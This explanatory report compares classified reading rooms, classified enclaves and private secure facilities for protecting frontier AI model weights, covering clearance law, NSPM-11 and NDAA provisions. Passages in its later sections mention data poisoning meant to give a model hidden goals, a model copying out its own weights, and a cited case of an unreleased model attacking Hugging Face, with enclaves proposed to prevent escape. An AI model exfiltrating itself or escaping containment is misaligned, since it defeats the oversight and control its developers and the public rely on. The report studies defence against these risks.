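# Classified reading rooms and classified enclaves for securing frontier AI developers

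## The two designs and the terms needed to compare them

Policy writers, most of them American, have proposed classified reading rooms and classified enclaves for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. A reading room is a small government-approved space where a few company employees read or hear what intelligence agencies know about threats to the company and misuse of its models. An enclave is a facility and computer network that holds the company's most valuable technical assets behind the strongest security available. The government classifies those assets and approves the defences around them.

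A reading room brings government secrets into a company, while an enclave keeps the company's own secrets from getting out. Most of the practical differences follow from this. A reading room can be a single room that only a handful of employees ever enter. An enclave has to be big enough for a computing cluster, and it changes the daily work of everyone who handles the models inside. A reading room also does not prevent theft by itself, because the company's security staff must act outside the room on what they learn there.

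### What there is to steal

The assets to protect are model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The files can run to terabytes, but copying them is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on protecting AI models from hostile states, warned in *Security* (2025) that a thief can also strip out the safety training the developer added before release. She noted that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, not only in data centres.

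Algorithmic secrets are the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train, held in code, documents and people's heads. Thiergart considers them much harder to protect than weights, because a secret can be as small as a couple of lines of code. An engineer can memorize that much and leave no trace on the network, whereas sending terabytes of weights out of a building at least shows up as network traffic.

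### What "classified" means

Classification is a legal status. It is not a measure of how well a building guards something. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out four conditions, all of which must hold before anyone may classify a piece of information:

- The person classifying it is an official with the authority to do so.
- The US government owns the information, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it.
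- The information falls into one of eight subject categories, one of which covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
- The official expects disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave".

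Government ownership or control is the awkward condition for AI. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), describes a national security establishment that depends on models and computing infrastructure built by private firms. A developer that trained a model with its own money cannot classify the weights by treating them as secret, and an official cannot classify them under the White House order unless the government first acquires some form of ownership or control. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. This could cause disputes over algorithmic secrets, since many of them begin as ordinary machine-learning research.

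### Clearing a person, a company and a room

The US government approves people, companies and places separately for work involving classified information, and these approvals are easy to confuse.

A personnel clearance is the government's decision that a person may be given classified information up to a stated level. Clearance alone does not give the person access to any particular file. Under the federal rule for contractors, whose terms appear in *Acronyms and Definitions* in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", meaning that someone who already holds the information has determined that the person needs it for their work.

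A facility clearance applies to a company as a legal entity, not to its buildings. It makes the company eligible for access to classified information but "does not convey authority to store classified information" (eCFR). A company can therefore hold a facility clearance and keep no classified information on its premises, with its cleared staff reading it only at government sites.

Accreditation is the formal decision that a space or computer system may hold classified information. The strictest rules apply to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which concerns or derives from intelligence sources and methods. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires that SCI be processed, stored, used and discussed only in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The head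 of an intelligence agency, or an official whom the head names, grants the accreditation and can withdraw it. Under a companion standard, *ICS 705-2*, the letter of accreditation begins a cycle of monitoring and re-evaluation that lasts as long as the facility does.

A SCIF is required only for SCI, so a Secret report that reveals nothing about intelligence sources may be kept in an approved safe in a room that is not a SCIF. A SCIF can also be any size. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) defines a secure facility as "a room, building or other space". Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run an AI cloud for US intelligence and defence agencies inside SCIF-accredited data centres. So an author who writes that an AI company needs "a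 SCIF" could mean a room with a table or a building full of chips.

### A day in a reading room

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the components of such an arrangement. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants one shared "AI Threat Fusion Center" rather than a room inside each company, but the daily routine would be much the same in either.

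Suppose the company's head of security holds the right clearance. She leaves her phone and watch outside, enters, and reads a report that a foreign intelligence service has been approaching employees of one of the company's contractors. If the report contains SCI, she may not discuss it with anyone outside an accredited space. Her uncleared colleagues manage the contractor's accounts and could quickly shut them off, but she cannot tell them why they should.

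The usual remedy is a tear line, the part of an intelligence report written so that it can be shared at a lower classification. The head of security might take back to her office one sentence recommending a review of that contractor's access, with nothing about how the government found out. Hersman considers tear lines and timed downgrading of older material essential to the scheme. That seems right, because without them the few people who use a reading room would be well informed but unable to explain their reasons to others.

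Few people would enter if, as Hersman expects, clearances for private-sector staff remain slow and the cleared group stays small and limited to US citizens. She would supplement this group with one-time "read-ons", in which an expert hears about one sensitive subject without gaining standing access to others. However, the definitions in the eCFR include a limited access authorisation for non-citizens, which covers information up to Secret but not Top Secret.

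Hersman would also have developers report to the government on suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and outputs, findings about their models' capabilities, and evidence of foreign targeting. She excludes identifiable user logs and proprietary information, so weights and algorithmic secrets would stay with the developers. Her centre goes beyond a reading room in one respect, because it would run classified evaluations of frontier models on its own computers and would need some access to the models to do so.

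Some of this exchange already happens case by case. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of a House committee in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet personnel, but the memorandum does not require anyone to build a reading room.

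### A day in an enclave

A researcher arriving at an enclave would pass armed guards and hand over her phone, USB drives and fitness tracker. She would work at an air-gapped computer, meaning one whose network has no connection to the outside. Her badge would open the doors to her own project and few others. AI Frontiers describes highly secure SCIFs in roughly these terms and predicts that a national AI project would need even more security, including checks on the origin of every computer component.

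Classification makes this a classified enclave, since the guards and the air gap would be the same whoever owned the building. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues for classification directly. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length on the harms of government secrecy, nevertheless wants a new classification system that treats high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets but leaves low-risk models alone. Government-audited data centres would house the high-risk models, and the people who work on them would need federal vetting and clearance.

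An enclave need not include the whole company. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a study by the research organisation RAND that ranks AI security on five levels, told AI Frontiers that even the highest level does not require everyone to work in a SCIF, because most work at an AI company never needs direct access to the full weights. That argument is weaker for algorithmic secrets than for weights, because the researchers who worked out how to train the next model still know how when they leave the enclave.

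Controlling what leaves an enclave is the harder problem. The weights must stay inside, but AI companies make money by sending a model's answers to customers over the internet. Nevo said that nobody yet has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that an attacker cannot extract the weights through the connection. Thiergart lists as an open question whether inference, the running of a finished model for its users, could continue at all at the highest security level. Rivals can also use a model's answers to train a smaller model to imitate it, a technique called distillation, and an enclave cannot prevent this once the developer sells those answers. An enclave therefore suits training and the period before release more easily than it suits the commercial use that follows. If the developer then copies the weights to ordinary commercial servers, thieves will target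 those servers instead.

### The private high-security enclave

Many calls for SCIFs around AI models are calls for a building standard. AI Frontiers, for instance, suggests data centres modelled on SCIFs, which a company could build without any official classifying anything. Such a facility is a private high-security enclave. It is built to similar physical and technical standards but run and accredited by the company, with nothing legally classified.

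Thiergart argues for this approach. Her SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry, wants US developers to have the option of RAND's highest security level within three years. She thinks the government's usual methods suit AI companies badly. Clearances take too long, a large share of the technical staff are not US citizens, the strict separation of teams that is normal in secret programmes would slow research too much, and leading engineers do not want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She describes her impression of the staffing as informal, based on her own dealings with the companies. Her argument does not need an exact figure, because classifying the work would exclude anyone ineligible for clearance, and a developer may be unable to replace even a few of those people.

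The drawback of a private enclave is that it lacks the legal force of classification. A person who handles classified information takes on duties to the government and faces its sanctions for failing to protect the material. In a private enclave, the company has to rely on employment contracts and ordinary commercial and criminal law. It also has to vet its staff without an intelligence agency's files. The help with vetting that the White House memorandum mentions might narrow that gap, because the memorandum does not make that help conditional on classification.

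| | Reading room | Classified enclave | Private high-security enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Classified threat information; no weights | Weights, training clusters or algorithmic secrets | The same assets, unclassified |
| Who owns the secret | The government | The company created it, but the government must own or control it to classify it | The company |
| Who accredits it | The government; for SCI, the head of an intelligence agency or a delegate | The government | The company |
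| Who may enter | A few cleared employees with a need-to-know, nearly all US citizens | Cleared staff with a need-to-know | Whomever the company vets and admits |

### The evidence there is

As of September 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to train its main models in a classified enclave, so any comparison of these designs rests on indirect evidence. That evidence includes policy proposals, technical standards for secure buildings and AI systems, an expert study of algorithmic secrets, the law on clearances, records of what secure facilities cost, and known thefts and leaks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks that handle secret and more highly classified data, but these networks run finished models and are not used for their main training. The closest parallel to such training is a Pentagon plan, reported in March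 2026, to let companies train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, drawing on MIT Technology Review, calls it the first known indication of such training for large language models. The plan is meant to keep the military's data secret, and the developer's original model stays outside. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that three national laboratories built to train one model across their separate sites, and which they hope to use with classified datasets. The laboratories kept their data on site and passed the model's weights between them, whereas a frontier developer's enclave would be built to keep the weights from moving at all.

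## What proposals for reading rooms ask for

Several think tanks and at least one developer have asked the US government to share more threat intelligence with AI companies, some of it classified. Hersman proposes a single shared centre. The others ask for channels, partnerships or seats in an existing forum, without saying where people would read classified reports. None of them recommends a classified room inside a company's offices, though that would be one way to share the intelligence they ask for.

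### A shared centre or a channel with no address

Hersman's argument starts with a dispute between the government and Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, the government forced the company to withdraw Mythos 5, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version of it with added safeguards. Anthropic objected that the government had acted over only a narrow method of bypassing the safeguards, and it restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman thinks both sides were improvising because they lacked a common set of facts and an established way to share secret information.

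Her remedy is a permanent body with secure rooms, classified computers and its own process for granting security clearances. She models it on the National Counterterrorism Center because that center has legal authority to handle information about Americans and can bring the NSA's technical staff together with the CIA's analysts. She does not say which agency should host the new body, but lists choosing one among the tasks for the first day. She also calls it an "enclave", although its purpose is to share threat information, not to store model weights.

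She would begin with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse of AI models. Theft of weights is not her main worry either, and foreign targeting of the companies is one item on a longer list of things they would report.

*After Mythos*, by Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, comes closer to addressing theft. It recommends that the NSA offer AI developers and the data centres that hold their weights a voluntary partnership already available to other industries, through which the agency would help them detect and analyse threats. It also recommends that ODNI become the government's collection point for information on AI risks and send warnings to agencies and companies through channels "at appropriate classification levels". One warning might therefore come as a Secret report and another as an ordinary email, and a company would need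 an approved room only for the first.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes between the intelligence and the experience that agencies could share with developers. Officials will have to withhold some intelligence because it would reveal sources or methods. But agencies have also spent decades running facilities at various levels of security, and they can share what they learned without revealing any source. CSET suggests sharing both through existing bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies that could act as a single point of contact.

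The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also prefers an existing type of institution. Many industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a members' organisation through which firms exchange data about cyber threats with each other and the government. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Homeland Security to set one up for AI threats to critical infrastructure. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends that the department admit AI developers too, because they have little experience of dealing with government. Most of its other advice on sharing is about information going from companies to officials, and includes better protection for whistleblowers.

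In a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) asked for classified and unclassified channels between AI developers and the intelligence agencies, and for faster clearances for industry staff. It wanted both sides to use the channels to share ordinary cyber intelligence and observations of foreign actors misusing models. CSET quotes AI companies more generally as asking President Trump to "streamline industry engagement with national security departments and agencies".

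| Proposal | Where staff would receive secrets | Who would mainly inform whom |
|---|---|---|
| Hersman | One shared centre, host undecided | Each side informs the other |
| Rosen and Covino | No site named; ODNI sends warnings at various classification levels | Agencies warn companies; companies report risks to the government |
| CSET | No site named; existing industry and government bodies | Each side informs the other |
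| CNAS | No site named; seats in an AI information-sharing centre | Mostly companies inform the government |
| Anthropic | No site named; a classified and an unclassified channel | Each side informs the other |

A classified channel that carries intelligence about sources and methods has to end in a SCIF, though, so Anthropic's request implies a room, either the company's own or one in a government building. The choice depends on how quickly the information goes stale. If hackers are already inside the network, the head of security needs to read the report that morning, and an on-site room is worth having. A quarterly briefing on what foreign intelligence services want from AI companies can happen in either place. A shared centre needs only one accreditation, but a company may not want to discuss a break-in where its competitors could hear of it.

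### Who would join, and on what terms

Hersman would staff her centre partly with people on loan. She cites the National Guard and the U.S. Digital Service as examples of temporary service, and suggests secondments in which the employer keeps paying the salary, which would avoid the gap between government and industry pay. Companies could also contribute in kind, drawing on what they already spend on safety. She gives no budget and no formula for dividing the costs.

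In return, Hersman would offer companies legal protection. A developer that discovers its model can help with a weapon may break export-control law by sending the details to someone else, so its lawyers will probably advise against sharing them. Competitors that pool information also risk an antitrust complaint. Hersman would address the antitrust risk by combining the companies' data inside the centre, with names removed, so that they never exchange it directly. She would also bar the government from using what companies share to punish them. After the events of June 2026, companies may care most about this last protection, because reporting a weakness in a model could otherwise give officials a reason to withdraw the model.

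Rosen and Covino propose a National AI Reserve Corps of cleared experts whom the government could call up in a crisis. Hersman mentions the idea as a possible source of staff. More people in the industry would then hold clearances, but they would see secrets while working for the government. An engineer who returned to her company after a month's service could not tell her colleagues what she had read, so the corps would help officials understand AI more than it would help companies resist spies.

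Congress has made the legal position less certain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed legal obstacles that had discouraged companies from giving the government information about cyber threats. It lapsed on 30 September 2025. By the following March it had lapsed twice in five months, and Congress had passed only short extensions, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). Officials can still warn a company during a lapse. A lapse is more likely to limit what the company tells the government in return, because its lawyers may hesitate to share what the warning led it to find.

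### What NSPM-11 orders

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, replaced one from October 2024. Most of it deals with how national security agencies buy, test and use AI, but section 4(c) deals with the security of the companies that build it. It gave the 120-day task of forming partnerships to four officials: the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. The aim is to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The White House listed six things that the partnerships "may include":

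- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which a friendly team attacks AI systems to find weaknesses
- help with vetting personnel
- joint research on security that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that which military suppliers already receive

The officials had to form partnerships, but they could comply by running exercises and funding research without sharing any intelligence. The section does not mention clearances or classified rooms. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes the effort as voluntary and compares it with a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity that an executive order had proposed three days earlier. Nguyen sees the offer as part of a bargain in which the government tries to influence the firms it depends on through large contracts and help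 with security research and threat intelligence. A company that loses its contracts under section 3(b) of the memorandum could still keep receiving threat intelligence if the agency granted a temporary waiver.

Hersman thought her centre would fit within section 4(c) and urged officials to include it in their response. She also criticised the White House's approach for concentrating on cyber threats and treating partnerships as one-off arrangements.

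Help with vetting may be as useful as threat intelligence. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, before its stock market listing in November 2026, told investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it. An agency could check an applicant against its own records and tell the company only whether it had concerns. Nobody at the company would need a clearance to hear that. But the company would have to turn someone away without knowing why, which is hard to defend if the applicant complains or the agency has the wrong person.

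The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, and it is unclear what the officials had done by then. Section 4(c) does not require them to publish the partnerships or report on them, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex, so a lack of announcements would be little evidence of whether they had acted. Some cooperation was under way by August, when *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

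On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton was already one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships. The force's brief is much wider than espionage. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has another 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* After the force's first meeting in mid-October, Clayton told CNBC that companies and the government both needed to be wary of foreign espionage, a general warning with little that engineers can act on (Frudd, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*,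 2026).

### From a briefing to a safer network

To see what a more specific warning would involve, suppose the NSA has secretly gained access to a server that a foreign state's hackers use. Its analysts find a tool there for stealing passwords and digital keys from the automated system that an AI company uses to build and test its software. That system can read the storage that holds the company's model weights, so anyone with the system's keys can read the weights too.

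The analysts first have to realise what they have found. If they do not know how AI companies store weights, they may file the tool with the many others that steal passwords. Even if they recognise it, they may be reluctant to tell anyone. CNAS points out that strict need-to-know rules can make officials overcautious. It cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that the government already had the intelligence it needed to anticipate them but had left it scattered among agencies.

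Next, the NSA has to decide whom to tell. The company's head of security has a clearance, but the engineer who runs the build system does not, so the agency arranges a one-time read-on for her. This takes time, and it may be impossible if she is not a US citizen. The agency would then have to brief a colleague who knows the system less well.

The two of them go to the reading room, where an official shows them how the tool works, what its files are called and which forty internet addresses the hackers use. They may not take notes out. The engineer will remember that the build system's keys are at risk, but not the forty addresses her team would need to search its records for a past break-in.

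She also cannot change the keys right after the briefing. If the company suddenly closes this one route, the hackers may guess that somebody has been reading their server, and the NSA could lose its access. The official therefore has to say during the briefing what the company may do and when. If he forgets, a careful employee will do nothing until she gets permission.

The agency then writes a tear line. It might advise AI companies to replace their build systems' keys, make new keys expire within an hour, and look for unusual reading of stored weights. The office that controls the source has to approve the text. It may remove the most useful detail because that detail could only have come from the hackers' own server, or it may take two weeks to decide. If the office cuts enough, the text will look like the general security advice that companies receive all the time, and the engineers will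 give it low priority.

Finally, people who have not heard the briefing have to change the company's ordinary, unclassified network. For example, replacing every key would break automated jobs for a day and delay a training run. If the manager of that run asks why the change cannot wait, the head of security is not allowed to say. The company could avoid this argument by agreeing in advance that the head of security may order such changes without giving a reason. This agreement needs no accreditation, and without it much of the work on the room may be wasted.

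Many warnings could fail somewhere in this sequence even if each stage usually succeeds. Suppose that each of the five stages (recognising the threat, choosing whom to tell, briefing them, approving the tear line and changing the network) succeeds four times out of five, an invented but not especially pessimistic figure. If the failures are independent, only about one warning in three will lead to a change on the network.

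### What the weights gain

The room in this story protects the NSA's access to the hackers' server. Its locks and its ban on phones keep the hackers from learning that someone has found their tool. They don't make the weights harder to copy, because the weights are on another network in another building, where the defences have not changed.

A briefing makes the weights safer only if staff act on it, and how much they can do depends on the state of their company's defences. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which relayed a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources. Reuters could not confirm the report. If it is true, both companies still have many known improvements to make, and a lack of classified information is probably not what holds them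 back. But a specific warning can help them decide which improvements to make first. The engineer in the invented case, for example, may already have spent a year meaning to shorten the life of those keys.

A good argument against classified briefings is that companies can get most of the benefit without them. Any competent security consultant would advise a company to use short-lived keys and to keep its build system separate from its weights. CSET similarly points out that agencies can teach companies how to run a secure facility even when they cannot share the intelligence behind the advice. Private firms also watch the same hackers, and CSET gives the example of Microsoft, which works with OpenAI to monitor attacks. In June 2024 the FBI, the NSA and ODNI joined companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir in an exercise on AI security incidents. CNAS credits that exercise and a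 second one in September with shaping a public guide to voluntary information sharing.

Companies can also hire people with government experience. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its own staff. Former officials are not allowed to reveal the secrets they learned in government, but they know how foreign services recruit people and break into buildings, and they can use that knowledge every day without entering a SCIF.

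This reply seems right about most threats to weights, but it fails when the intelligence is valuable because of a particular fact. A company cannot learn from general advice that a specific technician at its data centre is taking money from a foreign service, or that hackers can get into a device through a flaw its manufacturer does not know about. A private security firm usually learns of a method after someone has used it on a customer, whereas an intelligence agency may see the preparations. How often agencies have such reports about AI developers is secret, and CSET does not estimate how much of the benefit unclassified help would provide. A developer worried about its weights would therefore do better to start with ordinary defences, unclassified sharing and a quick process for tear lines, and to treat access to a reading room as a supplement for the rare report that names a person or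 identifies a flaw.

The case for classified briefings is stronger for biological weapons, the threat Hersman would tackle first, than for hacking. Hacking is common, so companies can learn about it from many public sources. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare, and most of what the government knows about them is highly classified. A developer designing safeguards against this misuse cannot buy a commercial report on how a hostile state's laboratory works, and may be able to learn it only in a secure room.

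## What proposals for government-classified training ask for, and the objections

Proposals to put frontier AI training under government secrecy often run together four different undertakings:

- studying an enclave, where officials write down what one would involve and nobody builds anything
- prototyping an enclave, where engineers build a small one to see whether the security works
- commissioning an enclave for government use, where agencies get secure data centres for running models they have bought or adapted
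- moving a company's main training into an enclave, along with its newest weights and the people who work on them

Only moving training into classified facilities would protect the weights a company is currently developing. A government data centre holding purchased models leaves the developer's own copies where they were. The best-known arguments are about moving training, but almost everything Congress and the White House have put in writing concerns studies, rules for contractors or data centres for agencies.

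### Two early calls for a national project

The case for moving AI training into classified facilities reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI systems far more capable than humans might well arrive before the end of the decade. He argued that as they came closer, the national security agencies would recognise what was at stake, and ideas that sounded outrageous in 2024 would reach the president, including locking down the AI companies and nationalising their research.

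This account of the essay comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year working out how a government-backed project might operate. They interviewed over 100 people, including intelligence professionals, researchers at the leading companies and executives who build data centres. By then, a commission that advises Congress on China had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI.

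Harris and Harris concluded that such a project would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and that the country might have to break ground on a gigawatt-scale site within months. They argue that security on this scale has to come early, because chips and buildings take years to change, but that few people will pay for it until the military importance of AI is obvious.

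### Studies and contract rules in Congress

Congress has considered something much smaller. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a bill introduced in June by two Republicans and two Democrats, would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most dangerous AI systems from theft. The agency would have to identify which levels of security, if any, call for substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing AI, though the bill states that identifying them would not authorise any regulation. The agency would also describe a "hypothetical initiative" to build such systems "in a highly secure governmental environment", covering matters such as vetting, access controls and counterintelligence. The bill requires only a description of this initiative and would not set it up.

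U.S. Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, but part of it has a counterpart in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), in force since 18 December 2025, requires the NSA to develop guidance for companies on defending AI against theft by hostile states. It does not require a study of a governmental environment for training AI, or an assessment of which security levels need government involvement. It also makes cooperation with developers optional, whereas the bill would oblige the NSA to consult them and visit their facilities.

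Another provision of the same act may matter more for enclaves, although it never mentions them. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it acquires and to impose them on the contractors that develop, store or host it. A paragraph on "extreme security risks" covers the most capable systems, and the strictest rules must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the legal term for government systems used for intelligence, military command or classified work. If the Pentagon applied those rules to a frontier model, the developer might have to build something close to a private high-security enclave.

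The scope of the rules is unclear. The definition covers the weights, source code, data and methods behind any AI system that the Pentagon acquires. But a developer that sells the Pentagon its standard model keeps the same weights on commercial servers for its other customers. Rules covering every copy of the weights would transform the developer's business, while rules covering only the Pentagon's copy would leave the others easier to steal. Congress told officials to tailor the rules narrowly and to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development, which makes the narrower rules more likely.

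The rules also address dangers other than theft. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) stresses the insider who tampers with training data so that a model pursues goals its users do not want. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that also concerns Pentagon contractors, includes a model's attempts to copy out its own weights in its list of security incidents.

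An amendment from June 2026 comes closer to a national project. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The amendment would require the Pentagon's chief AI officer to "assess the value" of a centralised, highly secure, Pentagon-led project to develop artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. The assessment would cover the project's size, location, staff, chain of command and defences against Chinese espionage, and the officer could conclude that the project is a bad idea.

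The amendment would also have the officer ensure that officials update classification guidance to cover advanced AI, and review how the Department of Energy handles Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The government treats Restricted Data as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private company. A similar category for AI would remove the requirement that the government own or control information before classifying it. Creating that category would probably take a new statute, but the amendment only orders a review.

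The House seems to have accepted Harrigan's proposal. His amendment No. 153, which concerns the same official, passed by voice vote in a large package, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The one-line description mentions tracking Chinese AI and preparing to counter hostile AI, but not a central project, so it is unclear whether the amendment still includes the assessment. In another package, the House accepted a study of whether existing security frameworks for AI data centres address espionage by states.

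The House passed the whole bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a later summary of the military spending bill, still refers to the defence act by a Senate bill number, which suggests that the act had not yet become law.

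### Data centres for the government's own use

Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to draw up a roadmap for supplying the national security agencies with computing power. The White House wanted the roadmap to include commissioning AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements", if Congress provided the money. The White House did not require officials to publish the roadmap.

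These facilities are for using AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes them as places to "run future AI systems at scale". OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* instead presents the same passage as a call for AI development facilities that would reduce intellectual property theft. The confusion is understandable, because the memorandum allows agencies to develop AI themselves when commercial products do not meet their needs, and engineers could later use a data centre built for running models to train them.

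Section 4(b) would not move any company's training into a government building, so OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest weights would be no safer than before. The risk might even rise a little, because section 4(f) orders agencies to start exchanging models across several enclaves, and each additional enclave could hold another copy to guard.

### A prototype that could become a refuge

The clearest proposal for a prototype comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. In a 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research, it recommends that defence and intelligence agencies, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and research centres such as RAND build a cluster that meets one of the top two of RAND's five security levels. The same bodies would agree on guidelines for protecting model weights, which developers could follow in their own buildings.

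The pilot would be a government data centre for running models, not training them. AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers would donate the hardware, and RAND estimates the smallest version would cost tens of millions of dollars. Agencies would use it for sensitive work, and developers could send a dangerous model's weights there "if the situation demands it".

Copying weights into a vault in an emergency would not make them safe unless the company also deleted every copy outside, and a thief may already have one by the time officials decide that a transfer is needed. Work on the transferred model would also stop, because the pilot could not train models. The prototype would be more useful as a test. Professional hackers could attack it and engineers could learn how much the security slows them down, which would provide measurements for the debate.

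### What the government can add

A foreign intelligence service has more staff and fewer legal limits than the company defending against it. It can bribe a technician, threaten an engineer's relatives abroad, tamper with equipment before delivery, and keep trying for years. IFP judges that well-resourced state hackers can already steal model weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. Harris and Harris say that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier developers.

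Much of Harris and Harris's evidence is anonymous. One researcher told them about a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work. Other insiders claimed that states regularly stole leading models' weights. The public cases Harris and Harris cite are less dramatic, and include a former Google engineer who took trade secrets and hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. These cases make the threat credible, but none is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

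Classification would add criminal penalties. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is already a federal crime, so classification would change less for a spy the FBI catches than for an engineer who describes a training technique to a friend at another company. If the technique were an ordinary trade secret, her employer would probably fire or sue her, but if it were classified, prosecutors could charge her whether or not anyone profited. Neither law does much about hackers who stay in countries such as China, where US authorities can't arrest them.

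Classification would also bring government vetting, which could uncover family and financial ties. Harris and Harris say China uses such ties to recruit sources, including US citizens. But companies might get some of this help with vetting under section 4(c) of NSPM-11 without classifying anything.

Counterintelligence is harder to get without the government. US agencies do not spy on American companies, and Harris and Harris suggest that China's leaders may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. Agencies that guard a classified programme have grounds to monitor its networks and to watch a suspected spy for months to learn who directs him, whereas a company's security team usually wants to remove him the same day.

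Competition gives companies a reason to underinvest in security. A former OpenAI researcher, who said he was guessing, told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders expected only mild punishment for poor security but could lose everything by falling behind in the race. If he is right, a rule that bound every developer would help, because none would fall behind the others by obeying it. The rule need not involve classification, and section 1513 of the 2026 defence act is an attempt to set one through contracts.

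Classifying a project also does not fix compromised equipment. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components that could contain hidden tools for surveillance or sabotage. A national project that took on the same parts, staff and code could also take on any spies and hidden tools already there.

A secure enclave might also keep a model from escaping. IFP cites an unreleased OpenAI model that in 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that testers could evaluate future models in a secure cluster with less risk of escape. This seems right, but the benefit comes from isolation, so a private enclave would provide it too.

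### Serving customers from outside the enclave

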